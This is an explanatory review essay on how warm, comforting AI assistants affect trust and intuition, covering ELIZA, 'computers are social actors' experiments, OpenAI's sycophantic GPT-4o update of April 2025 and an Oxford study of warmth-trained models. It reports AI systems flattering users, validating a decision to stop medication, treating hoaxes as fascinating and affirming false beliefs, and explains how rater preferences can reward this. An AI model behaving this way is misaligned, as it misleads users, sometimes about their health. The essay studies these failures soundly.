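# AI systems that put people at ease: comfort, trust and influence over intuition

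## What do comfort, trust and intuition mean when the other party is an AI?

Conversational AI systems are programs that answer people in ordinary language. Most current ones run on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to produce plausible continuations of what a user types. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that people increasingly turn to these systems for everyday advice. Much of that advice comes in a kind, patient tone that the user didn't ask for. This tone may help people think clearly about a worry, but it may also change what they think without their noticing.

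Suppose a man in his fifties has felt tightness in his chest, on and off, for two days. His doctor's office is closed for the night, so he asks the AI assistant on his phone whether he should worry. The assistant first tells him that this sounds frightening and that his worry makes sense. It then says that tightness like this very often comes from stress and that he has described a hard week, so he could rest and see how he feels in the morning. He feels relieved and goes to bed.

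People would probably use the word "trust" for several different things here. His relief is comfort, a feeling of being at ease and unthreatened. Going to bed is reliance, because he acted on the answer. Trust is a state of mind, his willingness to depend on the assistant for something that matters to him because he expects it to act well. Trustworthiness is about the assistant and whether it deserved that trust. That depends on things he cannot see, such as whether it would have asked about pain in his arm before talking about stress.

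Comfort, trust and reliance can easily occur without one another. Someone who consults an AI assistant at midnight might feel soothed and still ring an emergency line. They might also distrust the assistant thoroughly and go to bed anyway, because there is nobody else to ask.

### Trust as a judgement about ability, benevolence and integrity

The standard account of trust comes from research on workplaces. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, defined it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions because you expect that party to do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control them. They separated this willingness from the behaviour it often leads to. An employee may cooperate with a colleague she does not trust because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for any betrayal, or because she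 has no alternative. The same distinction applies to reliance on machines, so a count of how often people follow an AI's advice does not measure how far they trust it.

In this model, a person's trust in someone else depends partly on their general propensity to trust and partly on three perceived qualities of the other party. Ability is skill in a particular domain, so a person may trust an engineer to do a calculation but not to deal with an important customer. Integrity is adherence to principles that the truster finds acceptable. Benevolence is wanting to do the truster good, "aside from an egocentric profit motive". The three can vary separately, and a lack of any one can undermine trust. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a well-meaning mentor who does not know the organisation and can do real damage to a protégé's career.

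Benevolence is the part of the model that fits an AI worst. The man with the tight chest is dealing with software and the company behind it. The company has a profit motive, whatever else it may want for him, and people dispute whether the software wants anything at all. Yet the first sentence of the reply contained the verbal signs of goodwill. Mayer and colleagues expected evidence of benevolence to build up slowly as the two parties dealt with each other, and to influence trust more as it did. A fluent assistant can produce what looks like such evidence immediately. Their definition requires only that the truster perceive the other party as acting with a will of its own, so the model can apply to a machine that has no will.

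The sociologist Niklas Luhmann distinguished trust, in which a person sees that something could go wrong and goes ahead anyway, from confidence, in which the possibility never occurs to them. Someone who leaves the house each morning without thinking of carrying a weapon has confidence in this sense. The man in the example might have asked himself whether the assistant could be mistaken. If the reply was so soothing that the question never came up, he had confidence rather than trust, though a questionnaire the next day would probably record him as trusting.

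### Why warmth counts so early

Tone matters because people judge goodwill quickly and weigh it heavily. In *Universal dimensions of social cognition*, Fiske, Cuddy and Glick reviewed research on how people judge each other and concluded that they do so mostly on warmth (whether the other person means well) and competence (whether that person can act on their intentions). In one line of work they cite, these two dimensions explained 82 percent of the variation in how people perceived everyday social behaviour. In another, covering 200 character-trait words, warmth had a weight of 0.58 in people's overall evaluations and competence 0.42.

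People also judge warmth first. When viewers see a face for a tenth of a second, their judgements of its trustworthiness agree more closely with those people make without a time limit than their judgements of its competence do. Fiske and colleagues use "warmth" broadly, to include honesty and trustworthiness as well as friendliness, so it covers both benevolence and integrity in the workplace model. For AI, it is more useful to define warmth narrowly, as the impression, given by wording, voice or behaviour, that the other party means well and cares. A system can give that impression whether or not it deserves trust.

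According to Fiske and colleagues, one mean act can destroy a reputation for warmth, while kind acts do little to build one for somebody who already seems cold, because even bad people can be nice when it suits them. This asymmetry ought to protect people, since it makes a kind sentence from a commercial product very weak evidence of anything. Developers can train a model to be warm, and every user then gets the same manner. But the protection depends on an occasional unkind act that reveals a lack of warmth, and a consistently polite assistant may never commit one. People also have a modest tendency, called the halo effect, to assume that a warm person is competent and a competent person is warm. If it extends to machines, a warm reply will seem a little more competent than the same advice delivered coldly.

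### Intuition, and what an AI might do to it

An intuition is a judgement that comes quickly and feels right, without reasoning that the person can report. The judgement people make of a face after a tenth of a second is one example. The man may also have had an intuition, before he picked up his phone, that this tightness was unlike the kind he gets when he is overworked, without being able to say why.

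An assistant could help him notice his sense that something is off, perhaps by asking whether anything about the feeling is new and giving him room to answer. It could instead change the intuition. If it gently and repeatedly tells him that stress explains everything, the sense may fade, and "it's only stress" may come to feel like his own first thought. Or the assistant could replace the intuition, if he gets into the habit of asking it before considering what he thinks himself.

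These three can be hard to tell apart from outside. The man goes to bed calm in each case, so a user's report of feeling calmer cannot show which one happened. A question meant to help him notice something, such as "does it feel like pressure?", can also suggest it to him. Change is not always bad, since his alarm may have been mistaken, in which case a reply that dissolved it helped him. How much weight his feeling deserved depends on whether he has had the kind of experience that makes such feelings reliable. The distinction is therefore not enough to determine whether a reply did harm, but it identifies what an experimenter would have to measure.

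### Responding socially to a known machine

The man knows he is typing to a computer program, but that may not make him immune to its manners. Doubts about such immunity go back to the first chatbot, which Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, developed between 1964 and 1966. He named it Eliza after Eliza Doolittle, as IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* recounts. The program worked simply. Weizenbaum (1966) explained in *ELIZA* that key words in a typed sentence triggered rules for taking the sentence apart, and further rules assembled a reply from the pieces. Such rules could turn "I am unhappy" into "How long have you been unhappy?" although nothing in the program represented unhappiness.

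ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist when it ran a script called DOCTOR. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, was startled by how deeply people became involved with it. In 1976 he recalled that his secretary had watched him work on the program for months and surely knew what it was, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024), from the Eliza Archaeology project, reproduces the passage.

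The story has long been retold, but it shows less than people often claim. Someone typing personal things in front of her employer has good reason to want him to leave, whatever she believes about the software. Not everyone who worked on such programs shared Weizenbaum's alarm, either. The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby, who had collaborated with him for a while, pointed out that patients in state hospitals might see a therapist once a month if they were lucky. According to the Computer History Museum's *The Promise of the Doctor Program*, he argued that an artificial therapist available at any time was better than that, despite its drawbacks.

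Experiments began in the 1990s under the slogan "computers are social actors". Clifford Nass and his colleagues took well-established findings about how people treat each other, replaced one of the people with a machine, and ran the studies again, a method described in the communication textbook *A First Look*. *Anthropomorphism, Agency, & Ethopoeia* (1993) reported an early result: computer-literate people judged praise of a computer as more valid when it did not come from the computer itself, much as they would with a person.

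The best-known of these experiments concerned politeness. People tend to soften their opinion of someone when that person asks for it. To test whether they would do the same for a computer, Nass and his colleagues had Stanford students sit through a tutoring session in which a desktop machine presented 20 facts about American culture. The machine then tested the students, told them all that they had got 8 of 12 questions right, and praised its own teaching. It had no face or voice and called itself "this computer". The students then rated the session on 21 adjectives, some on the same machine and some on an identical one in another room. The index of positive ratings averaged 5.6 on the same machine and 4.5 on the other. The proposed evolutionary explanation was that human brains developed in a world where only living things behaved socially, so everybody automatically responds socially to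 anything that gives social signals.

That claim has not held up well. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the procedure with 132 participants, compared with about 20 in the original. Both groups averaged 5.7. Heyselaar suggests that people respond socially to a technology while it is new and stop once they are used to it. She also allows that people today may assume all computers are connected, so her participants may have been polite on both machines. The original study found a large effect, but with only about ten people per group, it was weak evidence for a claim about all people and all media.

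Flattery may be a different case, and Heyselaar did not retest it. In Fogg and Nass's *Silicon sycophants* (1997), 41 people worked on a task with a computer that gave them sincere praise, flattery or neutral feedback. Those who got flattery knew that it was unrelated to how well they were doing. They still reported a better mood than the neutral group and rated both their own performance and the computer more highly. Their responses resembled those of people who got sincere praise. The sample was small and the measures were self-reported, but the experiment directly tested the objection that such knowledge protects people, and it found that the knowledge did not cancel the effect.

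How far this applies to present systems depends on their social cues, which are much richer than those of a 1990s desktop. An anthropomorphic cue is a feature that invites people to treat a system as human, such as a name, a voice or talk of feelings. *Designing Personality-Adaptive Conversational Agents for Mental Health Care* cites research in which users who responded to such cues felt more comfortable with the agent. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* notes the failed replication but still predicts the social response with chatbots, because they are new and their cues are more advanced. If Heyselaar is right about novelty, the response should weaken as chatbots become ordinary.

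*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) suggests why the impression that a chatbot has a mind may last. Until recently only people could produce long, apt and novel conversation, so listeners treat such language as a sign of a mind. The paper calls this "linguistic pareidolia", after the tendency to see faces in clouds, and suggests that knowing the speaker is a program may not be enough to stop it. With ELIZA the impression broke down once the program gave a foolish reply, which soon happened. Language models make such mistakes less often, which could strengthen the impression without making it more accurate. *High- versus low-anthropomorphic-cue packages and health-information trust* points out that labelling a system as an AI also leaves the humanlike cues in place, though it may change how people interpret them.

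### What "by default" adds

A default is how a system behaves when the user has chosen nothing. Someone who downloads a companion app wants warmth and has some idea of what they are getting. The man with the tight chest wanted information about his symptom. He didn't choose the manner of the reply, and he never saw a plainer version to compare it with.

Default settings also affect who is exposed to a warm manner. If it is optional, it influences only people who seek it out, but as the standard setting of a general-purpose assistant it also reaches people who came for a recipe or a tax question, including those who would have declined it. The same holds for sycophancy, which means agreeing with, flattering or validating a user beyond what the facts or good judgement support. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports that, in one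 set of advice questions, AI models affirmed the people asking 48 percent more than humans did. Warmth differs from sycophancy, since a kind reply can still tell someone to call an ambulance, but a user who feels understood may struggle to tell them apart.

This raises moral and legal questions. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or subverts a person's judgement, although philosophers disagree about what exactly makes influence manipulative. Whether the reply manipulated the man may depend on whether it gave him a reason to stop worrying or only made the worry go away. It may also matter whether the company chose the tone because it keeps people using the product. He cannot easily consent to an influence he has not noticed, and being told that he is talking to an AI does not tell him how its tone affects him.

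Some AI systems engage in relationship-seeking, which is behaviour aimed at forming a social or emotional bond with a user, such as saying that they will be thinking of the user tomorrow. A user who comes back each time they are anxious may have found something that helps. They may also be becoming dependent, which means continuing to want or need something even as its benefit falls or it crowds out better things. One exchange isn't enough to tell which is happening, and the user may find it hard to tell too, because the replies will feel equally comforting either way.

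## How is a warm manner built into an AI, and what does it cost in accuracy?

The reply to the man with the tight chest was gentle partly because of decisions the developer made and partly because of side effects of training. A language model that has only learned to continue text has no settled manner, and it can continue an angry forum post as readily as a letter of condolence. Developers give it a manner by writing instructions, training it on examples of the tone they want, and rewarding the replies that people prefer.

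### Instructions and examples

The quickest way to give an AI a warm manner is to use a system prompt, which is text that the developer places before every conversation and that users normally don't see. The developer might use it to instruct the model to be friendly and acknowledge people's feelings. The developer can rewrite the prompt in minutes because the model itself stays the same.

To fine-tune a model for warmth, a developer collects conversations in which the replies have the right tone, then trains the model further to make similar replies more probable. The model picks up whatever the examples have in common, so if the warm replies also tend to avoid contradicting people, it may learn to do that too, even if the developer didn't intend it. Researchers can also shift a model's tone while it runs by adding a pattern of numbers, called a steering vector, to its internal activity.

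OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company that makes ChatGPT trains its models with both examples and rewards. OpenAI first fine-tunes a model on ideal replies written by people or existing models. It then scores the model's replies to prompts and adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The score combines several signals, including whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

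### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Rewards can produce warmth that nobody ordered. Suppose raters compare two answers to the same question. Both answers are correct, but one is warmer, and the raters choose that one 60 percent of the time. Developers commonly train a second model, called a reward model, to predict such choices by giving every answer a score. The usual formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, connects the scores to the choices. If d is the warmer answer's score minus the plainer answer's score, the probability P that a rater picks the warmer one is

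P = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), and therefore d = ln(P / (1 − P)).

When P is 0.6, d is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Every warm answer therefore scores about 0.41 higher than an equally correct plain one, even if neither the raters nor the developer was thinking about tone.

The next stage can enlarge this advantage. The developer trains the assistant to earn high scores, usually with a penalty of strength β for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. In the standard version of this training, the ideal result multiplies the assistant's original odds of giving the warm answer by e^(d/β). If it originally gave the warm and plain answers equally often, a β of 1 makes the odds 1.5 to 1, so it gives the warm answer 60 percent of the time, the same rate at which raters chose it. A β of 0.1 makes the odds 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, so it gives the warm answer 98 percent of the time.

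So far warmth has not reduced accuracy, because both answers were correct. Suppose the raters now compare a warm, wrong answer with a plain, correct one, and assume that the advantages of warmth and correctness add up. If the raters can check the facts, they might choose a correct answer over an equally warm wrong one 80 percent of the time, so being correct adds ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, to an answer's score. The plain, correct answer then scores much higher. On a difficult medical question, they might spot the correct answer only 55 percent of the time, so being correct adds just 0.20, and the warm, wrong answer scores higher. In this example, the two advantages are equal when raters recognise the correct answer 60 percent of the time.

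An answer that is both warm and correct still scores highest in every case, so these numbers don't make a trade-off inevitable. The difficulty arises when a correct answer has to contradict the user, which may seem cold. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy similarly, as a model learning replies that appeal to quirks in the people judging them without being better.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

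OpenAI encountered this problem publicly in the spring of 2025. It had already released five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and the next one reached all users by 25 April. OpenAI said the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. One user reported on Reddit that ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026).

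The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. This signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations also made the problem worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence that this was widespread.

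OpenAI's checks before the release did not stop the sycophantic model. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

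The trial with users was a poor safeguard because OpenAI judged such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just added to the training. If users' approval had pushed the model towards flattery in training, the model would probably also get more approval in the trial.

By Sunday OpenAI could see a problem with the model's behavior. It changed the system prompt late that night, which quickly reduced much of the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the replies had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". It promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. A few days later it also promised to treat personality problems as a reason to block a release, even when they are hard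 to measure.

This is OpenAI's account of its own mistake, and the company called its diagnosis an early assessment. It did not publish a comparison of the same update with and without the new signal, so nobody outside can tell how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. The evidence is better for the narrower point that users' liking for a model did not show that it was good for them.

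### Default personalities since GPT-5.1

OpenAI kept pursuing warmth after this. An earlier edition of its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave, had called for a default style that was "warm, empathetic, and helpful", according to OpenAI's summary. In November 2025 the company released GPT-5.1 and announced that its most-used version was "now warmer by default". OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) prints old and new replies side by side. When a user felt stressed and wanted relaxation tips, the older GPT-5 listed simple ways to ease stress. The new model also gave a list, but it began with "I've got you, Ron" and told him that his stress was totally normal with everything he had going on.

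In another example from the announcement, a user had spilled coffee on themselves before a meeting and asked whether everyone had thought them an idiot. GPT-5 replied that most people probably hadn't. GPT-5.1 replied, "no, they didn't", and added that anyone who noticed had probably respected the user for carrying on. The newer reply is more comforting partly because it is more certain, but the user's message contained nothing about the people in the meeting to justify the extra certainty. OpenAI picked the example to advertise the new tone, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens, but it does show that a change in manner can also change what a reply claims.

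Users could choose another manner from the presets in the same release, such as Professional, Candid, Efficient and Quirky. In December 2025, OpenAI added a separate setting for warmth, with the options "more", "less" and "default" (Ratnam, 2025, *New ChatGPT Personality Settings Allow Users to Adjust Warmth, Enthusiasm, Emoji Use*). The company has reason to be careful about changing the default, because users had grown attached to ChatGPT's personality and openly rebelled at earlier changes, according to Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025).

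In May 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.5 Instant the default ChatGPT model for everyone. In *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), it promised "a more natural conversational tone" and better use of what people had already told ChatGPT. Axios pointed out in *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) that greater accuracy and personalisation could make people rely on it more. Mirchandani (2026) reported in *OpenAI just made GPT-5.5 Instant more fun to talk to* that in June the company again made the model more conversational, and also better at giving advice.

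The emphasis changed in August. OpenAI said in *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) that the updated model for paying users gave more focused answers and offered "a helpful correction when simply agreeing wouldn't be useful". On 29 October it updated GPT-6 Luna, the model for free users, Go subscribers and people who don't log in, to make the replies shorter and less flattering. Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* explains that the main model for Plus and Pro subscribers did not change, so the default manner now differs between plans.

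OpenAI also published a new Model Spec in October. Tom's Guide reports that it drops most of the detailed rules on style and says models should adapt their tone to each person's preferences. If OpenAI's models follow it closely, ChatGPT will no longer have a single default manner for outsiders to examine. The tone a user gets may depend on what the system has inferred about them, which would make it harder for them to notice that the tone was designed.

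Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, also builds its models to keep up a "warm relationship" with users, and the companion services Replika and Character.ai design theirs for friendship and romance. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) cite these examples in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* to explain why they studied how warmth affects a model's answers.

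### Training five models to be warmer

The three researchers, who work at the Oxford Internet Institute, published their experiment in *Nature* in April 2026. They fine-tuned five models to be warmer and compared each one's answers with those of the original. The models were two sizes of Meta's Llama, one model each from Mistral and Qwen, and OpenAI's GPT-4o.

To create the training examples, the researchers started with about 100,000 conversations donated by ChatGPT users. They removed explicit material, sorted the rest by type, such as factual questions, creative tasks and requests for advice, and drew equally from each type. This left 1,617 conversations with 3,667 replies. GPT-4o then rewrote each reply in a warmer style, with expressions of empathy, informal wording, words like "we" and validation of the user's feelings. The researchers told it to keep the meaning and facts exactly the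 same.

To check that the training had worked, Ibrahim and colleagues used a measure called SocioT Warmth. It uses GPT-2, an older language model, to estimate how probable a text is after an opening like "My friend said" and after one like "The stranger said". Text that fits better after the friendly opening scores higher. All five models scored much higher after two passes through the training examples and then levelled off, so the researchers tested the versions from that point. Human raters also found the retrained models' replies warmer.

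The tests covered general trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical knowledge. The researchers drew on an established collection of questions for each topic, using all 125 on conspiracy theories and 500 from each of the other three. They reworded the medical exam questions to sound like a user asking about a brother or a daughter. GPT-4o marked the answers, and the researchers compared a sample of its marks with human judgements.

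The warm models made more mistakes on every test. Their error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. After allowing for differences between models and tests, the average increase was 7.43 points. Warmth training multiplied the odds of a wrong answer by an estimated factor of about 1.5, so a model that originally got 20 percent of the questions wrong would get nearly 28 percent wrong.

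The paper's abstract gives a much larger increase, 10 to 30 points, and the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* repeats it as a main finding. All four test averages are below 10 points, so increases of that size must come from particular combinations of model, question and wording. The 7.43-point figure is a better guide to the typical increase on a plain question.

Some of the warm models' wrong answers treated false claims as fascinating. When asked whether Hitler had escaped to Argentina, an original model said that he had killed himself in Berlin. The warm version invited the user to "dive into this intriguing piece of history together" and said that many people believed he had escaped. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), a web page about the experiment, gives an example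 closer to the man with the tight chest, based on a widespread hoax that coughing can stop a heart attack. A warm model called coughing "an interesting response" to a heart attack and found it fascinating that it could sometimes bring relief.

### Sadness and false beliefs

People who want comfort rarely type a bare exam question, so Ibrahim and colleagues also added a personal sentence to each question. The sentence expressed an emotion, a relationship with the model or how much depended on the answer. In other versions, the user stated a wrong answer as their own belief. The table gives the gap between the warm and original models in each case.

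| What the message contained besides the question | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.43 |
| High or low stakes | 7.42 |
| A relationship with the model | 6.55 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.24 |
| Any emotion | 8.87 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Sadness had the largest effect of any single emotion or relationship, while anger, happiness and closeness made no clear difference. This matters because sad people are among those most likely to want a warm reply. The result also fits the idea that the models had picked up the way people often soften the truth for a struggling friend. That idea doesn't obviously explain why the gap narrowed when users deferred to the model.

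When the user stated a false belief, error rates rose in both the original and the warm models, but they rose more in the warm ones. The researchers put every question to every model with and without the belief, so they could separate agreement with the user from ordinary ignorance. On questions with neither a belief nor an emotion, the gap between the warm and original models was 6.8 points in the same analysis. Overall, the warm models were about 40 percent more likely than the originals to confirm something false that the user had said. The experiment tested only models, so it cannot show how such confirmation affects users.

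### Was warmth the cause?

Fine-tuning can damage a model regardless of the examples' tone, so the researchers looked for other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest one lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often, so the training had not made them generally worse or less guarded. A developer who ran only these tests would have concluded that the warm version was safe to release.

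Length did not explain the result either. The warm replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877, and shorter replies contained slightly more errors. The increase in errors was still 6.99 points after accounting for length.

In the most informative check, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations, but with replies in a direct, concise and emotionally neutral style. These cold models stayed close to the originals or improved, with error rates from 3 points higher to 13 points lower, which suggests that fine-tuning itself did not cause the warm models' errors. The cold models also made fewer errors than the warm ones throughout, and the difference was statistically significant in 79 percent of the conditions.

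This comparison is good evidence, but it has weaknesses. The cold replies were more concise as well as less friendly, so the two sets of examples differed in more than warmth. For GPT-4o, the researchers had to use a gentler training setting for the cold version than for the warm one, which may have kept the cold version closer to the original model. They also checked only 50 of the rewritten replies against their sources. If GPT-4o made some facts vaguer while making the replies kinder, the models could have learned vagueness directly from the examples.

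A further test makes it less likely that this last explanation accounts for all of the losses. The researchers used a system prompt to tell three original models, which had never seen the rewritten replies, to be warmer. Similar losses appeared, though they were smaller and less consistent than after fine-tuning. When the user stated a false belief, the losses reached 14 points for the Qwen model and 12 for the larger Llama.

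The published paper is more careful than the version that first circulated. The preprint's title, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher's *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), presents the loss as a general fact, while the *Nature* title says only that warmth "can" reduce accuracy. Most of the figures barely changed. The preprint included cold versions of two models, and the final paper includes three. Both give a gap of 11.9 points for sad users, which the preprint described as nearly double the normal gap. The final paper compares it with a baseline of 7.43 points and reports an increase of 60 percent.

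### Does warmth have to cost accuracy?

All five models date from 2024, and the training method was simple. A company that builds a popular assistant combines many kinds of training and can reward accuracy and tone together. The researchers acknowledge this and say only that warmth and accuracy "may not be independent by default". They also think their tests could overstate or understate the loss of accuracy. The loss would be smaller in practice if people rarely combine a sad disclosure with a factual question. It could be larger in companion apps, which may train on much more emotional conversations than the ordinary ones used in the study.

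OpenAI's recent releases suggest that a model can gain accuracy and stay warm. The company says GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5 percent fewer false claims in internal tests "while keeping the warmth and personality" that users enjoy, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT's new default model is more factual and better at personalization*. Three months later, in August, OpenAI reported that replies to financial, medical and legal questions were 68 percent less likely to contain a factual error when they came from GPT-5.6 Sol than from GPT-5.5 Instant. These are the company's own measurements, but improvements of this size could easily outweigh a loss like the one the Oxford team found.

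They don't show that the loss has disappeared. Each release changed much more than the tone, and a plainer version of GPT-5.5 might have made fewer errors still. To find out, somebody would have to train two versions of a current model that differ only in manner and compare the results, as the Oxford researchers did with older models.

The October update to GPT-6 Luna comes a little closer to such a comparison, with the opposite result. OpenAI made the model less flattering, and it made more factual errors than the version of three weeks earlier on all six of the company's measures. It still made fewer than the model that free users had in August. Infobae also reports that scores on health questions fell, from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100 on HealthBench, OpenAI's main test of this kind, from 27.2 to 22.8 on a harder set of questions, and from 51.7 to 48.7 on a mental health test.

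These numbers might have been expected to rise if warmth always reduced accuracy. But the update also shortened the replies, by about 12 percent on the health questions, which left less room for warnings and qualifications. The health score was already adjusted for length, so brevity may not explain the whole decline. OpenAI gave no sample conversations or measurements to show how much flattery it had removed. Flattery is also only one part of a warm manner, so a model can stop praising people's questions and remain just as kind. The case is a warning that a less flattering assistant isn't automatically more accurate, but it can't settle how warmth affects accuracy.

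Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two remedies. Developers could reward warmth and accuracy jointly, so that a kind but wrong answer gets little reward. In the worked example above, this would mean raising the value of correctness well beyond 0.41, perhaps by having experts judge the questions that ordinary raters can't check. Developers could also train models on examples of warm disagreement, like that of a skilled therapist. A model trained this way might tell the man with the tight chest that two days of this must have been frightening, and that he should ring for medical help now because nobody can rule out a heart problem from a description. The researchers consider it an open question whether such training would preserve both warmth and accuracy.

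## Does a warm AI make people trust it more and follow its advice?

A wrong answer does harm only if somebody acts on it. If the man with the tight chest had doubted what the assistant said about stress, he might have called for help anyway, and the mistake would not have harmed him. The loss of accuracy that can come with warmth therefore matters more if warmth also makes people more likely to follow an AI's advice.

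A warm manner could plausibly make people feel close to an AI, which might lead them to trust it and then take its advice. Most experiments measure only part of this chain. Some researchers ask people how close they feel to the AI, others ask how much they trust it, and others observe what they do. The results differ enough that we can't reliably infer trust from closeness, or behaviour from trust.

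### Feeling close to an AI

Psychologists can quickly make two strangers feel close by having them take turns answering increasingly personal questions, a method called the Fast Friends Procedure. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) ran a 15-minute text version with 492 students in Germany. Each student answered eight questions, either small talk or more personal "deep talk". After each answer, the student read a partner's reply to the same question.

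Some of the replies came from six students who had answered the questions in a laboratory beforehand. The others came from PaLM 2, a Google model that the researchers had told to invent six students aged 25 and answer as them. The website added pauses to make the exchange seem live. Afterwards, the participants showed how close they felt to their partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles, each with more overlap than the last.

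In the first study, Kleinert and colleagues told all participants that their partner was a person. After deep talk, participants felt closer to the AI's invented characters than to the real students, with averages of 4.48 and 3.85. After small talk, they felt closer to the real students, with averages of 4.33 and 3.82, though that difference could have been due to chance. The researchers had predicted that people would feel closer to humans, especially when the questions became emotional.

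The AI probably did well because its characters revealed more about themselves than the human partners did, although what they revealed was fictional. On a measure that counts words about oneself, emotions and other people, the AI's deep-talk replies scored 38.0 and the humans' scored 32.3. Participants felt closer to partners who scored higher, and they also revealed slightly more about themselves to the AI. But this comparison involves only six human and six AI partners, and the researchers asked the human partners to answer each question within 90 seconds, which may have kept them from opening up.

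In the second study, the researchers also told some participants, truthfully or not, that their partner was an AI. These participants felt less close to their partner afterwards, averaging 3.72 compared with 4.17 for those who believed their partner was human, and they wrote shorter answers. Even so, participants who knew they were reading an AI's replies rose by about 1.0 on the closeness scale during the conversation, compared with 1.3 for those who took the same AI for a person. The test of whether the label changed the AI's advantage over humans was not statistically significant, so the paper's title overstates the evidence when it says that the AI beats humans "only when labelled as human".

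Unlike these partners, an everyday assistant doesn't usually claim to have a hometown and a difficult childhood, so it has less to disclose. It also responds to what the user has just said, while the partners' replies were written in advance. Both differences could affect how close people feel to it. The experiment therefore shows that people can feel close to something they know is an AI, but not how close they feel to a typical assistant.

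Different people may also feel close to different styles of AI. In *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits*, Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues (2026) had people write to two versions of a language model, one that imitated the language of anxiety and one that did not. People with anxiety reported a stronger connection to the version that imitated anxiety, even though they knew it was artificial. A worried person may therefore not feel closest to an AI with a calm, soothing tone.

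### Saying that one trusts it

Kleinert and colleagues had also planned to measure trust with a game in which a player decides how much money to give a partner, who may or may not return some of it. Giving more shows more trust because the player risks losing the money. Nearly half of the students gave the maximum, which left too little variation to compare the groups, so the researchers dropped the measure.

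Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, had more success with a similar game. They did the research at Google, which sells its own chatbots, but used OpenAI's GPT-4o. They first asked 1,100 people in ten countries to chat with it for about four minutes on everyday subjects such as food. About 68 percent found it at least somewhat humanlike, and 76 percent said they would like a more humanlike chatbot.

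When the researchers asked what had made the chatbot seem human or not, people mostly wrote about how the conversation flowed, whether the chatbot understood their point of view and how fast it answered. Fewer than one in 200 mentioned warmth, which suggests that users rarely single it out as something they are reacting to. Warmth may still have affected them, since 78 percent rated the chatbot as empathetic when asked directly.

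The main experiment involved another 2,400 people, 400 each from Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. The researchers separately varied the AI's presentation and its social behaviour. The presentation features were a human name and icon, informal language, emojis, and replies that varied in length and speed. The social features were empathy, warmth, friendly follow-up questions and adapting to the user's style. All participants knew they were talking to an AI.

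People rated the version with both groups of features as more human than the version with neither, by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale. They also wrote more to it. But in the trust game, they entrusted almost the same number of points to each version on average. The results ruled out a difference larger than a fifth of a standard deviation, which is conventionally considered a small effect. Overall, people didn't say they trusted it more either.

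Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that trust stayed the same because the humanlike features did not make the chatbot seem more competent or intelligent. That would fit Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's model of workplace trust, in which apparent goodwill is only one of the grounds for trust. A simpler explanation may be that four minutes of talk about food taught people nothing about whether the chatbot deserved their trust, however kindly it talked. The researchers warn that the result may not carry over to medical advice or a personal crisis. A chat this short also cannot show whether people become attached over weeks.

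The overall average may also hide differences between countries. In Brazil, people who got more humanlike versions said they trusted the AI more and were more inclined to see it as a friend. In Japan, the version with humanlike presentation but little social behaviour lowered stated trust and the wish to use the AI again. These comparisons were exploratory, with about 100 people per version in each country, so further experiments are needed to test whether the differences are real.

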